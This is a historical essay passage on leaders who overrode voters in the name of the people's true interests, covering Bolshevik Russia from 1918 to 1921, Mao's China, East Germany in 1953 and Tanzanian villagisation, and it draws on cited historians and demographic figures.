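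In *Speech On The Dissolution Of The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1918) told the executive committee on the night of the dissolution that the people "have not yet fully understood the October Revolution". A few sentences later he said that "we have carried out the will of the people". He may have meant only that the soviets had already spoken for them. Otherwise the two remarks are consistent only if the people's will is what they would want once they understood. His draft decree of the same day says that the working classes had learned from experience that parliaments were obsolete. So, in Lenin's account, people who could not have known what was happening in mid-November had learned this by early January.

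Some of his listeners disputed this. According to press reports in *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918), a socialist named Stroev said the Left SRs had lost faith in the Assembly in about an hour and a half, and asked whether the people could have done the same. His colleague Sukhanov called the claim that the people had lost faith a lie. David Riazanov, a Bolshevik, said the Assembly had never been a fetish for him, but that one day was too short for anyone to judge it. He and another Bolshevik, Lozovskii, voted against the decree.

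Lenin later defended the dissolution on other grounds. In a 1919 study of the election, which Serge summarises, he treated the figures as reliable and argued that the Bolsheviks had won power because they were overwhelmingly strong at the decisive points, the capitals and the nearby fronts. The working class, he argued, could then use state power to win over the peasants. This argument is more candid than the one about outdated lists because it concedes that the party lacked a majority when it took power. It relies instead on later endorsement.

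### Luxemburg's reply

Luxemburg, who had criticised Lenin's plan for the party in 1904, was in a German prison in 1918 when she wrote her assessment of the revolution. Luxemburg, in *The Russian Revolution*, accepted most of the factual case against the Assembly. It reflected the Russia of the Provisional Government, and she agreed that the Bolsheviks should not have entrusted the revolution to it. But what followed from this, she argued, was that they should have annulled it and arranged new elections "without delay". (She wrongly thought the voting had taken place before October, but since the parties had drawn up their lists by then, the mistake does little damage to her argument.)

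Trotsky had drawn the broader conclusion that people learn too fast during a revolution for elections to keep up, especially in a large country with poor communications. Luxemburg replied that he treated an assembly like light from a distant star, as if it could only show voters' views as they were on election day. She argued that assemblies change after an election because crowds, strikes and newspapers put pressure on their members. She cited England's Long Parliament, which at first deferred to Charles I and later had him executed.

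That example is weaker than she thought. In December 1648, before Parliament put the king on trial, soldiers kept out the members who wanted to negotiate with him, so an armed minority was responsible for much of the change in Parliament's opinion. Her main argument still holds. She granted that democratic institutions have faults, but thought that abolishing them was worse, because it removed the political activity of the mass of the people, which alone could correct those faults. In a later chapter Luxemburg said that Lenin and Trotsky had chosen "the dictatorship of a handful of persons".

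Scholars still disagree about whether Luxemburg changed her mind. *Rosa Luxemburg's Attitude towards the Russian Revolution after the November Revolution* (2017) points out that she opposed calling elections for a National Assembly in Germany at the end of 1918 and wanted power to go to the workers' councils instead. That position brings her closer to Lenin on what kind of body should rule, but it does not answer her objection to a party that refuses to hold another vote. When the German elections went ahead, she urged her party to take part, but its congress outvoted her.

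### The soviet elections of 1918

Trotsky's argument about speed could be a reason to prefer soviets to parliaments. Employers had no vote in the soviets. Workers elected deputies in their factories and could, in principle, recall them at any time, so a soviet should follow opinion closely. The Bolsheviks had called this a higher form of democracy, so when workers began to demand new soviet elections in early 1918, the demand tested the party under its own rules.

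They lost many of these elections. Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, credits Brovkin, in *The Mensheviks' Political Comeback* (1983), and the historian Roy Medvedev with showing that Mensheviks and SRs won popular majorities in every provincial capital that held elections that spring. Shubin (2019), in *From the Power of the Soviets to the Power of the Party*, describes what happened next in several towns:

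| Town | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yaroslavl | 47 Mensheviks and 13 SRs against 36 Bolsheviks | Red Guards broke up the new soviet's first meeting on 9 April, and the authorities arrested the opposition leaders |
| Sormovo | At least 20 Mensheviks and SRs against 15 Bolsheviks and two allies | The Bolsheviks and their allies left, formed their own body and declared that it held power |
| Kostroma | A majority for the Mensheviks and SRs | The Bolsheviks refused to hand power to "counter-revolution" and later ran the soviet without the majority |

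Workers in Yaroslavl struck in protest. The Bolsheviks later took away the local railwaymen's representation to win the next election. At Sormovo, an industrial town near Nizhny Novgorod, the party's supporters told the majority that it could still discuss trade union, economic and cultural matters. They reasoned that only deputies who accepted Soviet power could exercise that power. The government had earlier applied the same condition to the Constituent Assembly and was now applying it to a soviet.

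Shubin warns against exaggerating the swing against the Bolsheviks. The towns they lost were sometimes important, but they were scattered. In a count of 105 district soviets, the Bolsheviks' share of seats fell from 66 per cent in March to 45 per cent between April and August, while the Left SRs' share rose from 19 to 23 per cent. The Bolsheviks remained the largest party in much of the country.

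The last big contested election took place in Petrograd in June. Workers in operating factories elected 262 deputies, of whom 127 were Bolsheviks, 46 SRs, 32 Left SRs, 29 Mensheviks and 28 independents. This was a good result for a party that had governed through eight months of hunger and unemployment, and Rabinowitch (1987), in *The Evolution of Local Soviets in Petrograd*, thinks the factory campaign was relatively free. But the organisers had reserved other seats for trade unions, district soviets, military units and closed factories, where the Bolsheviks were strong. The unions alone filled 144. The reserved seats guaranteed a Bolshevik majority before anyone voted, which suggests the party did not trust the workers to give it one.

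On 14 June, four days before the Petrograd vote began, the soviets' central executive expelled the Mensheviks and SRs, accusing them of organising armed revolts. Some SRs were certainly doing so by then, but Shubin argues that the two parties' part in the fighting was still unclear and that the Bolsheviks had been preparing the decision since the start of the month. Pyotr Smidovich, a Moscow Bolshevik, objected at a party conference that free re-election was what made a soviet a soviet, and that it would no longer be one if the party excluded deputies the workers had chosen. The naval base of Kronstadt, whose soviet had contained several parties since early 1917, went through the same purge that summer, as Getzler (1983) recounts in *Kronstadt 1917-1921*.

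### What the workers wanted

Historians disagree about what these votes meant. Rosenberg concludes that workers mostly wanted food, jobs and effective help from the state, which no party could have provided, and that we should not treat their votes mainly as a political rejection of the Bolsheviks. He thinks many who voted for the Mensheviks or Left SRs were looking for "better" Bolsheviks. When the army demobilised, orders for weapons stopped, and nearly 60 per cent of Petrograd's industrial workers lost their jobs. An opposition movement, the Conference of Factory Representatives, drew much of its support from the hardest-hit plants. In 28 factories that sent delegates, employment had fallen by an average of 50.5 per cent since January 1917, compared with 21.6 per cent in 36 large factories that did not.

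Brovkin's reply of 1985 has a title that states his own view, *Politics, Not Economics Was the Key*.

Rosenberg's own evidence partly supports Brovkin. On 9 May guards fired on hungry workers at Kolpino, near Petrograd, and protests spread. Rosenberg found more than seventy strikes, demonstrations and hostile meetings in the city over the next eight weeks. About forty were against shootings, arrests or other repression, and very few were directly about wages, prices or unemployment. Seven large meetings in May called for the Constituent Assembly to return. But displaced metalworkers took part in over three-quarters of the protests, while most textile workers, who had kept their jobs, protested only about food.

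These findings are compatible. Losing a job may make someone angry enough to demand a free election, and she can still mean the demand. Anyone who says that her politics is "really" about bread is inferring what she wants from her situation and setting aside what she says, much as a vanguard party does. Rosenberg is more convincing when he says that a protest vote is not a commitment to the opposition's programme, but voters are entitled to remove a government without being enthusiastic about the opposition.

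The Conference called a general strike for 2 July. Newspapers estimated that as many as 100,000 of the city's 146,000 workers supported its aims. The government made sympathy for the strike a crime, arrested organisers and set up machine guns at railway junctions. Most trains ran as usual, and Rosenberg thinks repression was only part of the reason. In 1917 workers could blame the employers and hope that a new order would help them, but by 1918 the employers had gone and the opposition had no convincing plan for restoring production.

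### Kronstadt and the Tenth Congress

By the end of 1920 the Bolsheviks, now called the Communist Party, had defeated the main White armies, which had fought to overthrow them. Armed detachments were still seizing grain from the peasants, and people in the cities were hungry. In February 1921 strikes broke out in Petrograd, and the sailors at nearby Kronstadt supported the strikers.

The crew of the battleship *Petropavlovsk* declared that the existing soviets did not express the will of the workers and peasants. They demanded new elections by secret ballot, with freedom to campaign beforehand, and freedom of speech for workers, peasants, anarchists and left-wing socialist parties. They also wanted the release of socialist prisoners, equal rations, an end to the Communist Party's privileges in the armed forces, and freedom for peasants to use their land as they liked if they hired no labour.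 They did not want the Constituent Assembly back, and *The Bolsheviks and Workers' Control* (Brinton, 1970) quotes a passage in which they consigned it to "the region of the damned". They were asking for the soviet democracy that the Bolsheviks had promised in 1917. The Red Army stormed the fortress on 17 March.

The party's Tenth Congress was meeting in Moscow, and over two hundred of its delegates left to join the attack. In *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P*, Lenin argued that the rebels' support for soviets did not count in their favour, because the party's enemies had accepted Soviet slogans and could disguise themselves "even as the most Left-wing Communists". His claim had some basis, since opponents of the revolution did welcome the revolt, but it left the sailors no way to show that they were sincere. Opposing the soviets would have made them open enemies,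 and Lenin took their support for soviets as a sign that hidden enemies were using them. He also told the congress that the people at Kronstadt wanted neither the Whites nor the Communists, but that there was no other choice, much as he had said in 1902 that there were only two ideologies.

The leadership's main critics inside the party were the Workers' Opposition, whose best-known members were Alexander Shliapnikov, a metalworker who had been the first commissar of labour, and Alexandra Kollontai. The group wanted an elected congress of producers to run the economy. In *The Workers Opposition*, Kollontai (1921) complained that when workers tried to open a canteen or a nursery, officials refused them materials, even those the workers had already found themselves. She called for elections in place of appointments, and for factions to be free to present their views. But she wanted these freedoms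 for party members and trade unionists, and thought it reasonable to restrict everyone else's initiative during a civil war. She also wanted the Central Committee to become "the organ of class thought". Her group accepted that the party should lead the class, and some of the group's leading members fought against the Kronstadt rebels.

In his answer, which Brinton quotes, Trotsky defended overriding the workers' wishes as openly as any Bolshevik did. He accused the Workers' Opposition of having "made a fetish of democratic principles" and of placing the workers' right to elect representatives above the party. The party, he said, was entitled to its dictatorship even if it "temporarily clashed with the passing moods of the workers' democracy". He did not say how long a mood had to last to count as more than passing. In 1904 he had warned that Lenin's methods would lead the party to substitute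 itself for the class. Now he admitted that the party and the class might want different things and said that the party should prevail.

In his resolution against the Workers' Opposition, Lenin argued that hunger and ruin made people waver in a mainly peasant country, and that the wavering spread from small proprietors to the workers. He said the Communist Party should prevail because only it could train a vanguard able to withstand this. He also attributed the Workers' Opposition itself to "petty-bourgeois" influence within the party. He had used this kind of explanation in 1902 for workers who settled for higher wages, and by 1921 he was applying it to veteran Bolshevik metalworkers who thought that workers should have more power. The resolution made spreading their ideas incompatible with party membership.

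A companion resolution ordered every group within the party that had its own platform to dissolve, on pain of expulsion. Members could still criticise individually, and Lenin promised more discussion bulletins. A secret clause let the party's leading bodies expel members of the Central Committee by a two-thirds vote. The delegate Karl Radek said he felt that the rule "may even be turned against us", but he voted for it. In 1937 a Moscow court sent him to prison as an enemy of the people.

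At the same congress the party gave up seizing grain and let peasants sell what remained after a fixed tax. The change largely met a grievance that strikers, peasants and sailors had all raised. The party had been wrong about a policy that affected most of the population, and it changed course only after uprisings. Luxemburg had predicted that a government without elections would lose its means of correcting mistakes. The leaders could have concluded that the people sometimes knew their interests better than the party did. They made the economic concession but allowed no rival party to claim credit for it.

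A year later, Lenin told the Eleventh Congress that war and the ruin of industry had left Russia without a proletariat in Marx's sense, because the people now in the factories were often not real proletarians. Shliapnikov congratulated him on being the vanguard of a class that did not exist. Lenin's description was partly true, since the cities had emptied and many militant workers had died at the front or become officials. But the party claimed authority on the grounds that it expressed the workers' interests. If the existing workers did not count as the class, nothing they said or voted for could show that the party had misrepresented it.

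### Doctrine or emergency

The Bolsheviks' defenders have two good points. The first is that the party came to power with a lot of popular support. New Politics calls October "the most democratic revolution in history", though it adds that the workers' democracy which followed died within a few years. The philosopher Peter Hallward argues that Lenin relied on the will of the masses and did not replace it with his own. Hallward thinks a people form their will by organising and acting together, so a record of their preferences on one day may miss it. In 1917 workers joined factory committees, soldiers elected Bolsheviks and peasants seized land without waiting for a parliament. Boris Sokolov, an SR who helped plan the Assembly's defence, conceded that ordinary people understood the soviets better and preferred them. When the SRs set up a rival government on the Volga in 1918, few people rallied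 to it.

This is a strong defence of October, but by the following spring it counts against the government. The Yaroslavl strikers and the Kronstadt sailors also organised and acted together, often in the same places and institutions as before. If collective action shows what people want when it brings a party to power, it must also show what they want when they turn against that party.

The government also faced a real emergency. By the summer of 1918, as Serge describes it, the republic had shrunk to roughly the territory of fifteenth-century Muscovy. The White commanders respected the Assembly no more than Lenin did, and one of them, Admiral Kolchak, overthrew what remained of the SR government in November. A Bolshevik could reasonably fear that if his party gave up power, a military dictatorship would take it. Economic collapse also pushed the party towards central control. Smith finds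 in *Red Petrograd* that the Bolsheviks at first planned to expand workers' control of the factories, but dropped the idea when industry collapsed.

The civil war can explain only part of this, because the large-scale fighting began in late May 1918. Lenin wanted to postpone the election within days of taking power, and Red Guards broke up the Yaroslavl soviet more than a month before that fighting started. There was already a smaller revolt in the south, which Lenin cited in the Theses. An emergency can justify a government in acting quickly and postponing a vote, but it does not show which party should govern. The Mensheviks and SRs also had plans for feeding the cities and ending the war, and voters could have compared them with the Bolsheviks' plans.

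Doctrine does not fully explain the Bolshevik leaders' conduct. Riazanov, Lozovskii and Smidovich were Bolsheviks too, and they thought that people should be able to vote the party out or at least judge the Assembly for themselves. Officials also had reason to stay in power because they would otherwise lose their posts, and perhaps their lives. The doctrine gave them a way to discount bad results. They could blame a defeat on outdated candidate lists, hunger, peasant influence or disguised enemies, and each of these explanations was sometimes partly true. But the leaders did not test any of them by holding another free vote.

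The best evidence that the emergency was not the whole reason comes from May 1921, after the White armies had gone and Kronstadt had fallen. The metalworkers' union, which had supplied many of the party's supporters in 1917, met to choose its leaders. The Central Committee sent a list of its preferred candidates. The Communist delegates rejected it by 120 votes to 40, but the Central Committee appointed leaders of its own choosing anyway.

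## Rule in the people's name in China, Eastern Europe and Tanzania

The Bolsheviks began to overrule Russian voters while their country was collapsing, so the effects of their doctrine are hard to separate from those of the emergency. The communist parties of China and Eastern Europe were secure in power for most of the 1950s, as was Tanzania's ruling party in the 1970s. Their leaders also claimed to know what the people needed and had more time than Lenin to find out whether they were right.

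### The mass line

Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese Communist Party until his death in 1976, thought that officials who relied only on their own ideas would go wrong. In *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership*, Mao (1943) wrote that correct leadership is always "from the masses, to the masses". Officials should collect people's "scattered and unsystematic ideas", study them, make them systematic, and then explain them until people "embrace them as their own" and act on them. The results would show whether the ideas were correct, and officials would begin again with what people now thought. This procedure, the *mass line*, gives ordinary people a larger role than Lenin's 1902 pamphlet does, because the party's ideas are supposed to start with them.

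Suppose that in a village of 200 households, 90 complain about rent, 60 cannot get an ox at ploughing time, and 50 want officials to leave them alone. One official concludes that the villagers should share oxen and bargain with the landlord together, and they may well recognise this as better than anything they had proposed. Another official hears the same complaints and concludes that the villagers want to pool all their land. Nobody asked for that, but it would deal with both the rent and the shortage of oxen. Both officials can say that they have systematised the people's ideas.

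Mao's test of an idea was whether it works when people act on it. This is a good test if villagers can refuse. When most households decline to pool their land, the official who proposed it learns that he misunderstood what they wanted. But if he can force them to pool it, they will act on his idea whether or not they have embraced it, so their compliance doesn't show that he understood them.

Mao also divided the masses in any place into the relatively active, the intermediate and the relatively backward, and told leaders to rely on the active to win over the rest. An official can therefore classify a villager who objects as backward. Liu Shaoqi, then Mao's closest colleague, complained in 1945 that some officials had given way to "the erroneous ideas of the masses", and that others had alienated people by ordering them about. Both faults are real, but an official who hears an objection has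 to judge which one he risks committing, and only his superiors can overrule him. People outside the party may say that it has misunderstood them, but they have no power to make it respond.

In an October 1944 speech, Mao seemed to rule out ever overriding people's wishes. He said that the masses may need a change without yet wanting it, and that the party should then "wait patiently" until most of them wanted it. He claimed to know their true interests but accepted that their expressed will should determine when the party acted.

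### The Great Leap Forward

By 1955 Mao was less patient. He compared officials who wanted to slow the creation of collective farms to a woman tottering on bound feet, and said the peasants were ahead of them. Nearly all peasant households belonged to collectives by the end of 1956. Some had slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and others tried to leave. In 1957 the party invited the public to criticise it, then labelled about 550,000 of the critics as rightists.

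The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was meant to industrialise China within a few years. Officials merged the collectives into huge communes, where peasants ate in shared kitchens and could not keep their own grain. Provincial leaders competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, almost twice the previous year's harvest, though its statisticians later put the harvest at about 200 million.

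When villages failed to deliver grain they did not have, officials often concluded that the peasants were hiding it. In January 1959 Zhao Ziyang, a party leader in Guangdong province, reported that a campaign in one county had uncovered large hidden stocks, and Mao circulated his report. Some peasants did hide grain, because they expected to need it. But officials who believed in hidden stocks could explain any shortage without doubting the harvest figures, and could blame it on the people going hungry.

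Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had visited villages in his native Hunan and doubted the figures reported for the Great Leap Forward. In July 1959, at a meeting of party leaders in Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements but criticised its exaggeration and "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". Mao had the letter printed for everyone at the meeting and treated it as an attack on the party. The leadership condemned Peng as the head of an anti-party clique and replaced him as minister. In the campaign that followed, the party denounced or punished more than three million members and officials as right opportunists. Peng had roughly followed the mass line, but even he, in calling the fanaticism "petty-bourgeois", had blamed the party's mistakes on the influence of the wrong class.

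### Counting and explaining the deaths

The government took its grain after the autumn harvest, and deaths peaked in the spring of 1960. Estimates of famine deaths between 1959 and 1961 run from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale, through 30 million, by Judith Banister, to 45 million, by the historian Frank Dikötter. Each is the total number of deaths minus the number expected in normal years, and both numbers are uncertain. Coale stayed close to the official death rates, while Banister allowed for unregistered deaths. Dikötter used reports in party archives, which often give higher numbers than the published county histories. China had about 650 million people, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by one per 1,000 adds about 2 million famine deaths over three years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter set the normal rate too low.

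Bad weather and the loss of farm labour to industry reduced the harvest, but China still had enough food to prevent mass starvation. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside had about 2,329 calories a day left per person. They estimate that people needed 804 calories a day to stay alive, averaged over children and adults, and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. Since millions starved anyway, some rural areas must have had far less food than others.

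They found that the death rate was higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, and that this was true only in the famine years. Their explanation is that the government set each region's quota in advance, based on earlier harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. The following figures are invented, but show how this could happen when harvests fall by a fifth everywhere:

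| Grain per person | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota set in advance | 180 kg | 30 kg |
| Expected to remain | 220 kg | 220 kg |
| Actual harvest | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| Left after the quota | 140 kg | 170 kg |

The plan would have left both regions with the same amount of food. Because nobody adjusted the quota, the people who grew more food had less to eat.

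Meng and colleagues used data from 19 provinces with 77 per cent of the population. Because officials had falsified harvest reports, they also estimated production from weather, soil and other data that were harder to manipulate. For counties, which have no usable death records from the period, they counted how many people born around the famine were still alive at the 1990 census. The pattern remained. They calculate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, and cite research by Kung and Chen that attributes about 16 per cent to the radicalism of provincial leaders.

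This research does not show that a doctrine about true interests caused the famine. Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid quotas to a weak state, in which political tensions and poor communications made it hard to respond to a bad harvest. A government without such a doctrine might have set quotas the same way. But the party had created much of the tension itself. A county secretary who asked for a lower quota in November 1959, three months after Peng's fall, risked punishment as a right opportunist. This risk helps explain why the government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims were already dead.

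In 1961 the government sent its grain reserves to the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported. It blamed the famine on the weather and local officials, and encouraged peasants to punish the officials. Liu Shaoqi spent several weeks that spring in his home district in Hunan. In January 1962 he told a party conference that peasants in Hunan had called the disaster three parts natural and seven parts man-made. He thought they were right about many places. Mao later had him purged, and he died in custody in 1969.

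### The rising of June 1953 in East Germany

The Socialist Unity Party (SED), which governed East Germany under Soviet supervision, announced a rapid programme of building socialism in July 1952. This meant collective farms, very heavy taxes on small businesses and pressure on the churches. The party maintained in a 1953 document that its peace policy was "identical" with the interests of the peoples, and it did not think it was imposing its own preferences.

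East Germans could not vote the party out, but they could leave through Berlin, where the border was still open. About 166,000 people left in 1951, 182,000 in 1952 and 122,000 in the first four months of 1953, according to the party's own statistics, cited in Ostermann's *East German Uprising*. The leaders first responded by proposing to close the border.

The new leaders in Moscow were more alarmed, and ordered the SED to change course. On 9 June 1953 it publicly admitted mistakes and promised concessions to farmers and businesses. But it kept a recent increase in work norms, the output workers had to produce for their pay. On 15 June builders in East Berlin petitioned the prime minister, Otto Grotewohl, to cancel the increase, and he ignored them. The next morning about 300 of them marched towards the city centre, and as the crowd grew it began to call for political changes as well. By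 nine o'clock on 17 June some 25,000 people stood outside the main government building. Soviet tanks cleared the streets. Ostermann reports that more than 500,000 people in over 560 places joined the first wave of protests, and that the authorities arrested 8,000 to 10,000 people and executed at least 20.

The party's leaders briefly gave two explanations for the stoppages. On the evening of 16 June, Grotewohl told party activists that the vanguard of the working class had lost touch with the masses and that the workers' dissatisfaction was justified. Walter Ulbricht, the party's general secretary, also admitted mistakes, but then asked where the "West Berlin provocateurs" were. His explanation prevailed. *The Failed Adventures of Foreign Agents in Berlin* (1953), on the front page of Neues Deutschland, stated that foreign agents in West Berlin had planned the stoppages, and this remained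 the official view until 1989.

A longer analysis for the party leadership, *The Report to the SED Central Committee* (1953), shows how the party could admit that workers had valid complaints without admitting that they disagreed with it. Party officials accepted that the norm increases, bad organisation and a shortage of tools had angered people. But they described the anger as a "pretext" that hostile forces had used to draw workers into a "fascist coup". They traced the strike to a steamer trip on 13 June, where building workers had discussed their grievances, and cited a former SS officer who had been prominent at one plant. They attributed the strikers' call for free elections to instigators from West Berlin, although they also recorded that workers at many plants had made this demand from the start of their strikes.

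In another document the SED called workers' indignation at the new norms justified, and cited a Dresden factory that had raised its norm by 33 per cent without checking conditions there. Grotewohl later insisted in the party journal Neuer Weg (1953) that only the warmongers had suffered a defeat, not the workers.

The charge of western interference had some basis. RIAS, an American radio station in Berlin that most East Germans listened to, had encouraged passive resistance and spread the news of the strikes. According to Ostermann, though, no American agency instigated the demonstrations, and RIAS refused to act as the strikers' mouthpiece. Radio news of the Berlin builders' strike does not explain why people in more than 500 other places also wanted to strike.

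The playwright Bertolt Brecht, who lived in East Berlin and had publicly supported the government, responded with a poem to a leaflet claiming that the people had forfeited the government's confidence. He asked whether it would not be easier for the government to "dissolve the people / And elect another" (*Two Poems by Bertolt Brecht*). The poem was first published in 1959, after his death, in a West German newspaper, according to The Left Berlin's *Berthold Brecht and the 1953 East Berlin Workers’ Uprising*.

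The government withdrew the norm increase and promised more consumer goods, so it learned something from the uprising. But Ulbricht kept his post and removed two leading critics from the leadership. In 1961 his government closed the Berlin border with a wall. This stopped the mass departures that had embarrassed it, but did not show that people were happier to stay.

### What voters chose in 1989 and 1990

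Polish communists crushed the independent trade union Solidarity in December 1981, but by early 1989 a failing economy and new strikes had led them to negotiate with it. The two sides agreed to reserve 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for the communists and their allies, and to let anyone compete for the other 161 and for all 100 seats in a new senate. In June 1989 Solidarity won all 161 of the open seats in the lower house and 99 in the senate. The government had also put up 35 of its leading figures without opponents. They needed only half of the valid votes, but so many voters crossed them off the ballot that 33 lost.

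East German officials announced that 98.85 per cent of voters had supported the single official list in the local elections of May 1989. Citizens who watched the counts accused the officials of fraud. After the Berlin Wall opened that November, East Germany held its first free national election on 18 March 1990, with a turnout of 93 per cent. An alliance led by the Christian Democrats, which wanted rapid unification with West Germany, won 48 per cent of the vote. The Social Democrats won 22 per cent, and the renamed ruling party won 16 per cent.

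These results show how little an official vote of nearly 99 per cent had revealed about what people wanted. They do not show what East Germans would have chosen in 1953, since the voters of 1990 had lived through another 37 years of party rule. West German parties also paid for and ran much of the campaign, and the government in Bonn had offered a currency union. A loyal communist could still say that western money had misled the voters. In Poland, communists could make their case to voters again. In 1993 Polish voters made an alliance led by former communists the largest group in parliament, and four years later they voted it out of government.

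### Villagisation in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, was a Catholic schoolteacher who had no theory of a vanguard class. He called his socialism *ujamaa*, a Swahili word for familyhood, and modelled it on an idealised African extended family. *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2012) describes how Nyerere hoped from 1967 to gather a scattered rural population into villages, where people would farm together and have schools, clinics and clean water within reach. Joining was voluntary at first, and Nyerere insisted that only people willing to live in an ujamaa village could create one.

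Most farmers stayed where they were, and by the end of 1973 only about 15 per cent of the population had moved. Nyerere complained that the peasants had done almost nothing in return for what his government had done for them, which included abolishing a tax and expanding health care. In November 1973 he announced that living in villages was an order. The ruling party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), could instead have concluded that people did not think the villages worth the trouble. Juma Mwapachu, an official, later explained that the state had to act as a father and make people choose a better life for themselves.

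James C. Scott, who had studied the Malaysian rice farmers, analysed the campaign in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials moved at least 5 million people between 1973 and 1976, often by truck, and sometimes burned their old houses so that they could not return. They preferred to set the new houses in straight rows along roads, which left families far from their fields, water and firewood. Scott reports that some 60 per cent of the new villages stood on dry land unsuited to permanent farming, as the farmers had known. Their scattered plots had let them use patches of better soil and spread their risks, but planners saw the plots as backward. Food production fell, partly because of drought, and Tanzania had to import large quantities of grain. Many people drifted back to their land when the officials lost interest.

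Scott thought that governments in many countries had made the same mistake, because planners prefer arrangements they can see and measure from an office. Lal objects that he makes Tanzania's village policy seem more rigid and sinister than it was, and treats it as a version of something every modern state does. She points out that the policy's call for self-reliance drew on popular ideas about parasites and exploitation as well as on British colonial schemes and Mao's China, and that officials disagreed about how much help villages should get. *Building a Peaceful Nation* (2015) describes the government's earlier village schemes partly as an effort to establish sovereignty at the grass roots.

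Lal is right that a wish for control doesn't fully explain the motives. Many villagers also wanted the clinics and schools. But her evidence shows that compulsion began before 1973. In 1968 Nyerere gave village committees the power to punish "idlers" who stayed out of projects that, according to the order, the people had agreed on. A farmer might have stayed away because he thought a project was a waste of time, but the government had already classed him as lazy.

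Tanzania's rulers were far milder than China's, and no famine of comparable size followed. From 1965 voters could usually choose between two TANU candidates for each seat, and they defeated several ministers, but they could not vote against the party or its policy. The government also abolished elected local councils in 1972 and the farmers' cooperatives in 1976. Farmers could have used either to tell Nyerere that a site had no water. In a 1984 interview, he named the two abolitions as the decisions he would not repeat.

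### How leaders lose the evidence against them

In all three places, leaders decided that people who disagreed were mistaken or manipulated, and then found it harder to discover their own mistakes. One reason is that subordinates stop reporting bad news. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a county's harvest has failed. If the harvest is good, the local secretary always says so. If it has failed, an honest secretary admits it nine times in ten, but a frightened one only once in ten. When an honest secretary reports a good harvest, the leader can lower his estimate of failure to about 4 per cent. The same report from a frightened secretary should lower it only to about 28 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from it. If he doesn't realise that his secretaries are frightened, he will be too sure that the harvest was good and will go on taking grain.

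Leaders can also receive bad news and explain it away. East Germany's rulers had plenty of information. Local party branches reported candidly on the disappointment and confusion of June 1953, and by 1989 the secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees. But a leader who attributes complaints to western agents will respond to an accurate report with more police. Explaining away bad news can do more damage where secretaries are afraid to report it, because the rare official who still admits a failure is almost certainly telling the truth. Peng did something close to this, and Mao dismissed him for it.

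Tyrants have always punished people who brought bad news, and needed no doctrine about true interests to do so. In 1943 between 2 and 3 million people died in a famine in Bengal under the British, who did not claim to express the Bengalis' real will. This suggests that most of the harm comes from people having no way to remove their government. The doctrine adds to it by making sincere leaders less likely to heed complaints. A cynical ruler may privately believe the complaints he suppresses, and can change course when they threaten him. Nyerere seems to have believed that he was helping people who did not understand what was good for them, so their reluctance gave him a reason to push harder.

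Leaders did sometimes correct themselves, usually after an uprising or a disaster, as the Bolsheviks had in 1921. A less painful correction began in 1978, when families in Xiaogang, a village in the Chinese province of Anhui, secretly divided their collective land and farmed it separately, and harvests rose. Provincial officials protected such experiments, and by 1984 household farming had spread across almost the whole country and the national grain harvest was a third larger than in 1978. The party had finally applied Mao's test by letting people try their own idea and looking at the result. Many peasants had already wanted household farming in the 1950s.

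### Did the gains require overruling people?

Mao's government also saved many lives. Life expectancy in China rose from about 40 years around 1950 to about 65 by 1980, despite the famine, as the state vaccinated children, trained village health workers and taught people to read. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared this record with India's, which had been about as poor in the late 1940s and had elected its governments since. By the 1980s about 12 Indians in every 1,000 died each year, compared with 7 Chinese. With China's death rate, India would have had about 3.9 million fewer deaths in 1986. At that rate, ordinary poverty and disease in India caused as many extra deaths every eight years as the Great Leap famine, which Drèze and Sen estimated killed nearly 30 million people.

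Any argument against vanguard rule that cites the famine must also account for this comparison. India's elected governments looked after the poor much less well than China's did. Drèze and Sen thought that elections and a free press had protected Indians from famine because mass starvation is easy to report and embarrasses a government, but that politicians can much more easily ignore children who are always slightly underfed. China's leaders were committed to feeding and treating the poor, but no newspaper or opposition party could force them to notice when their policies were starving people.

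The comparison shows what a committed government can achieve, but not that it had to overrule anyone. Few peasants had to be forced to accept a clinic or a vaccine. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Kerala, whose voters elected a communist government in 1957 and removed and re-elected left-wing parties several times afterwards. Its governments spent heavily on schools and health, and by the early 1990s people there lived slightly longer than the Chinese, and more of the women could read. Sen later compared fertility in the two places. China introduced a compulsory one-child policy in 1979, and its fertility rate fell from 2.8 children per woman that year to 2.0 in 1991. In Kerala, the rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 without compulsion.

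Kerala had advantages, including a long tradition of schooling and educating girls, and its example does not prove that every country could have done the same. A defender of Mao can also point out that communes paid for much of China's rural health care, and that most village insurance schemes collapsed when the party dissolved the communes in the early 1980s. That is a good argument for collective funding, which elected governments can provide through taxes. It would justify forcing people into communes only if there had been no other way to raise the money.

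Tanzania's gains are easier to separate from compulsion. According to official figures, adult literacy rose from about 33 per cent in 1967 to 61 per cent in 1975, when the government was still moving people into villages. Much of the improvement therefore came from a literacy campaign that did not depend on relocation, although relocation may have helped primary schools expand later.

Some people who lived under these governments remember them fondly. In a 2009 Emnid survey for the German government, 49 per cent of eastern Germans said that East Germany had had more good sides than bad, and another 8 per cent said that life there had been happier and better than in reunified Germany. Many eastern Germans had lost jobs or status after 1990, and had reason to miss secure work and cheap child care. But about four in five eastern Germans approved of unification in a Pew Research Center survey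 the same year.

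## Overruled majorities that later changed their minds

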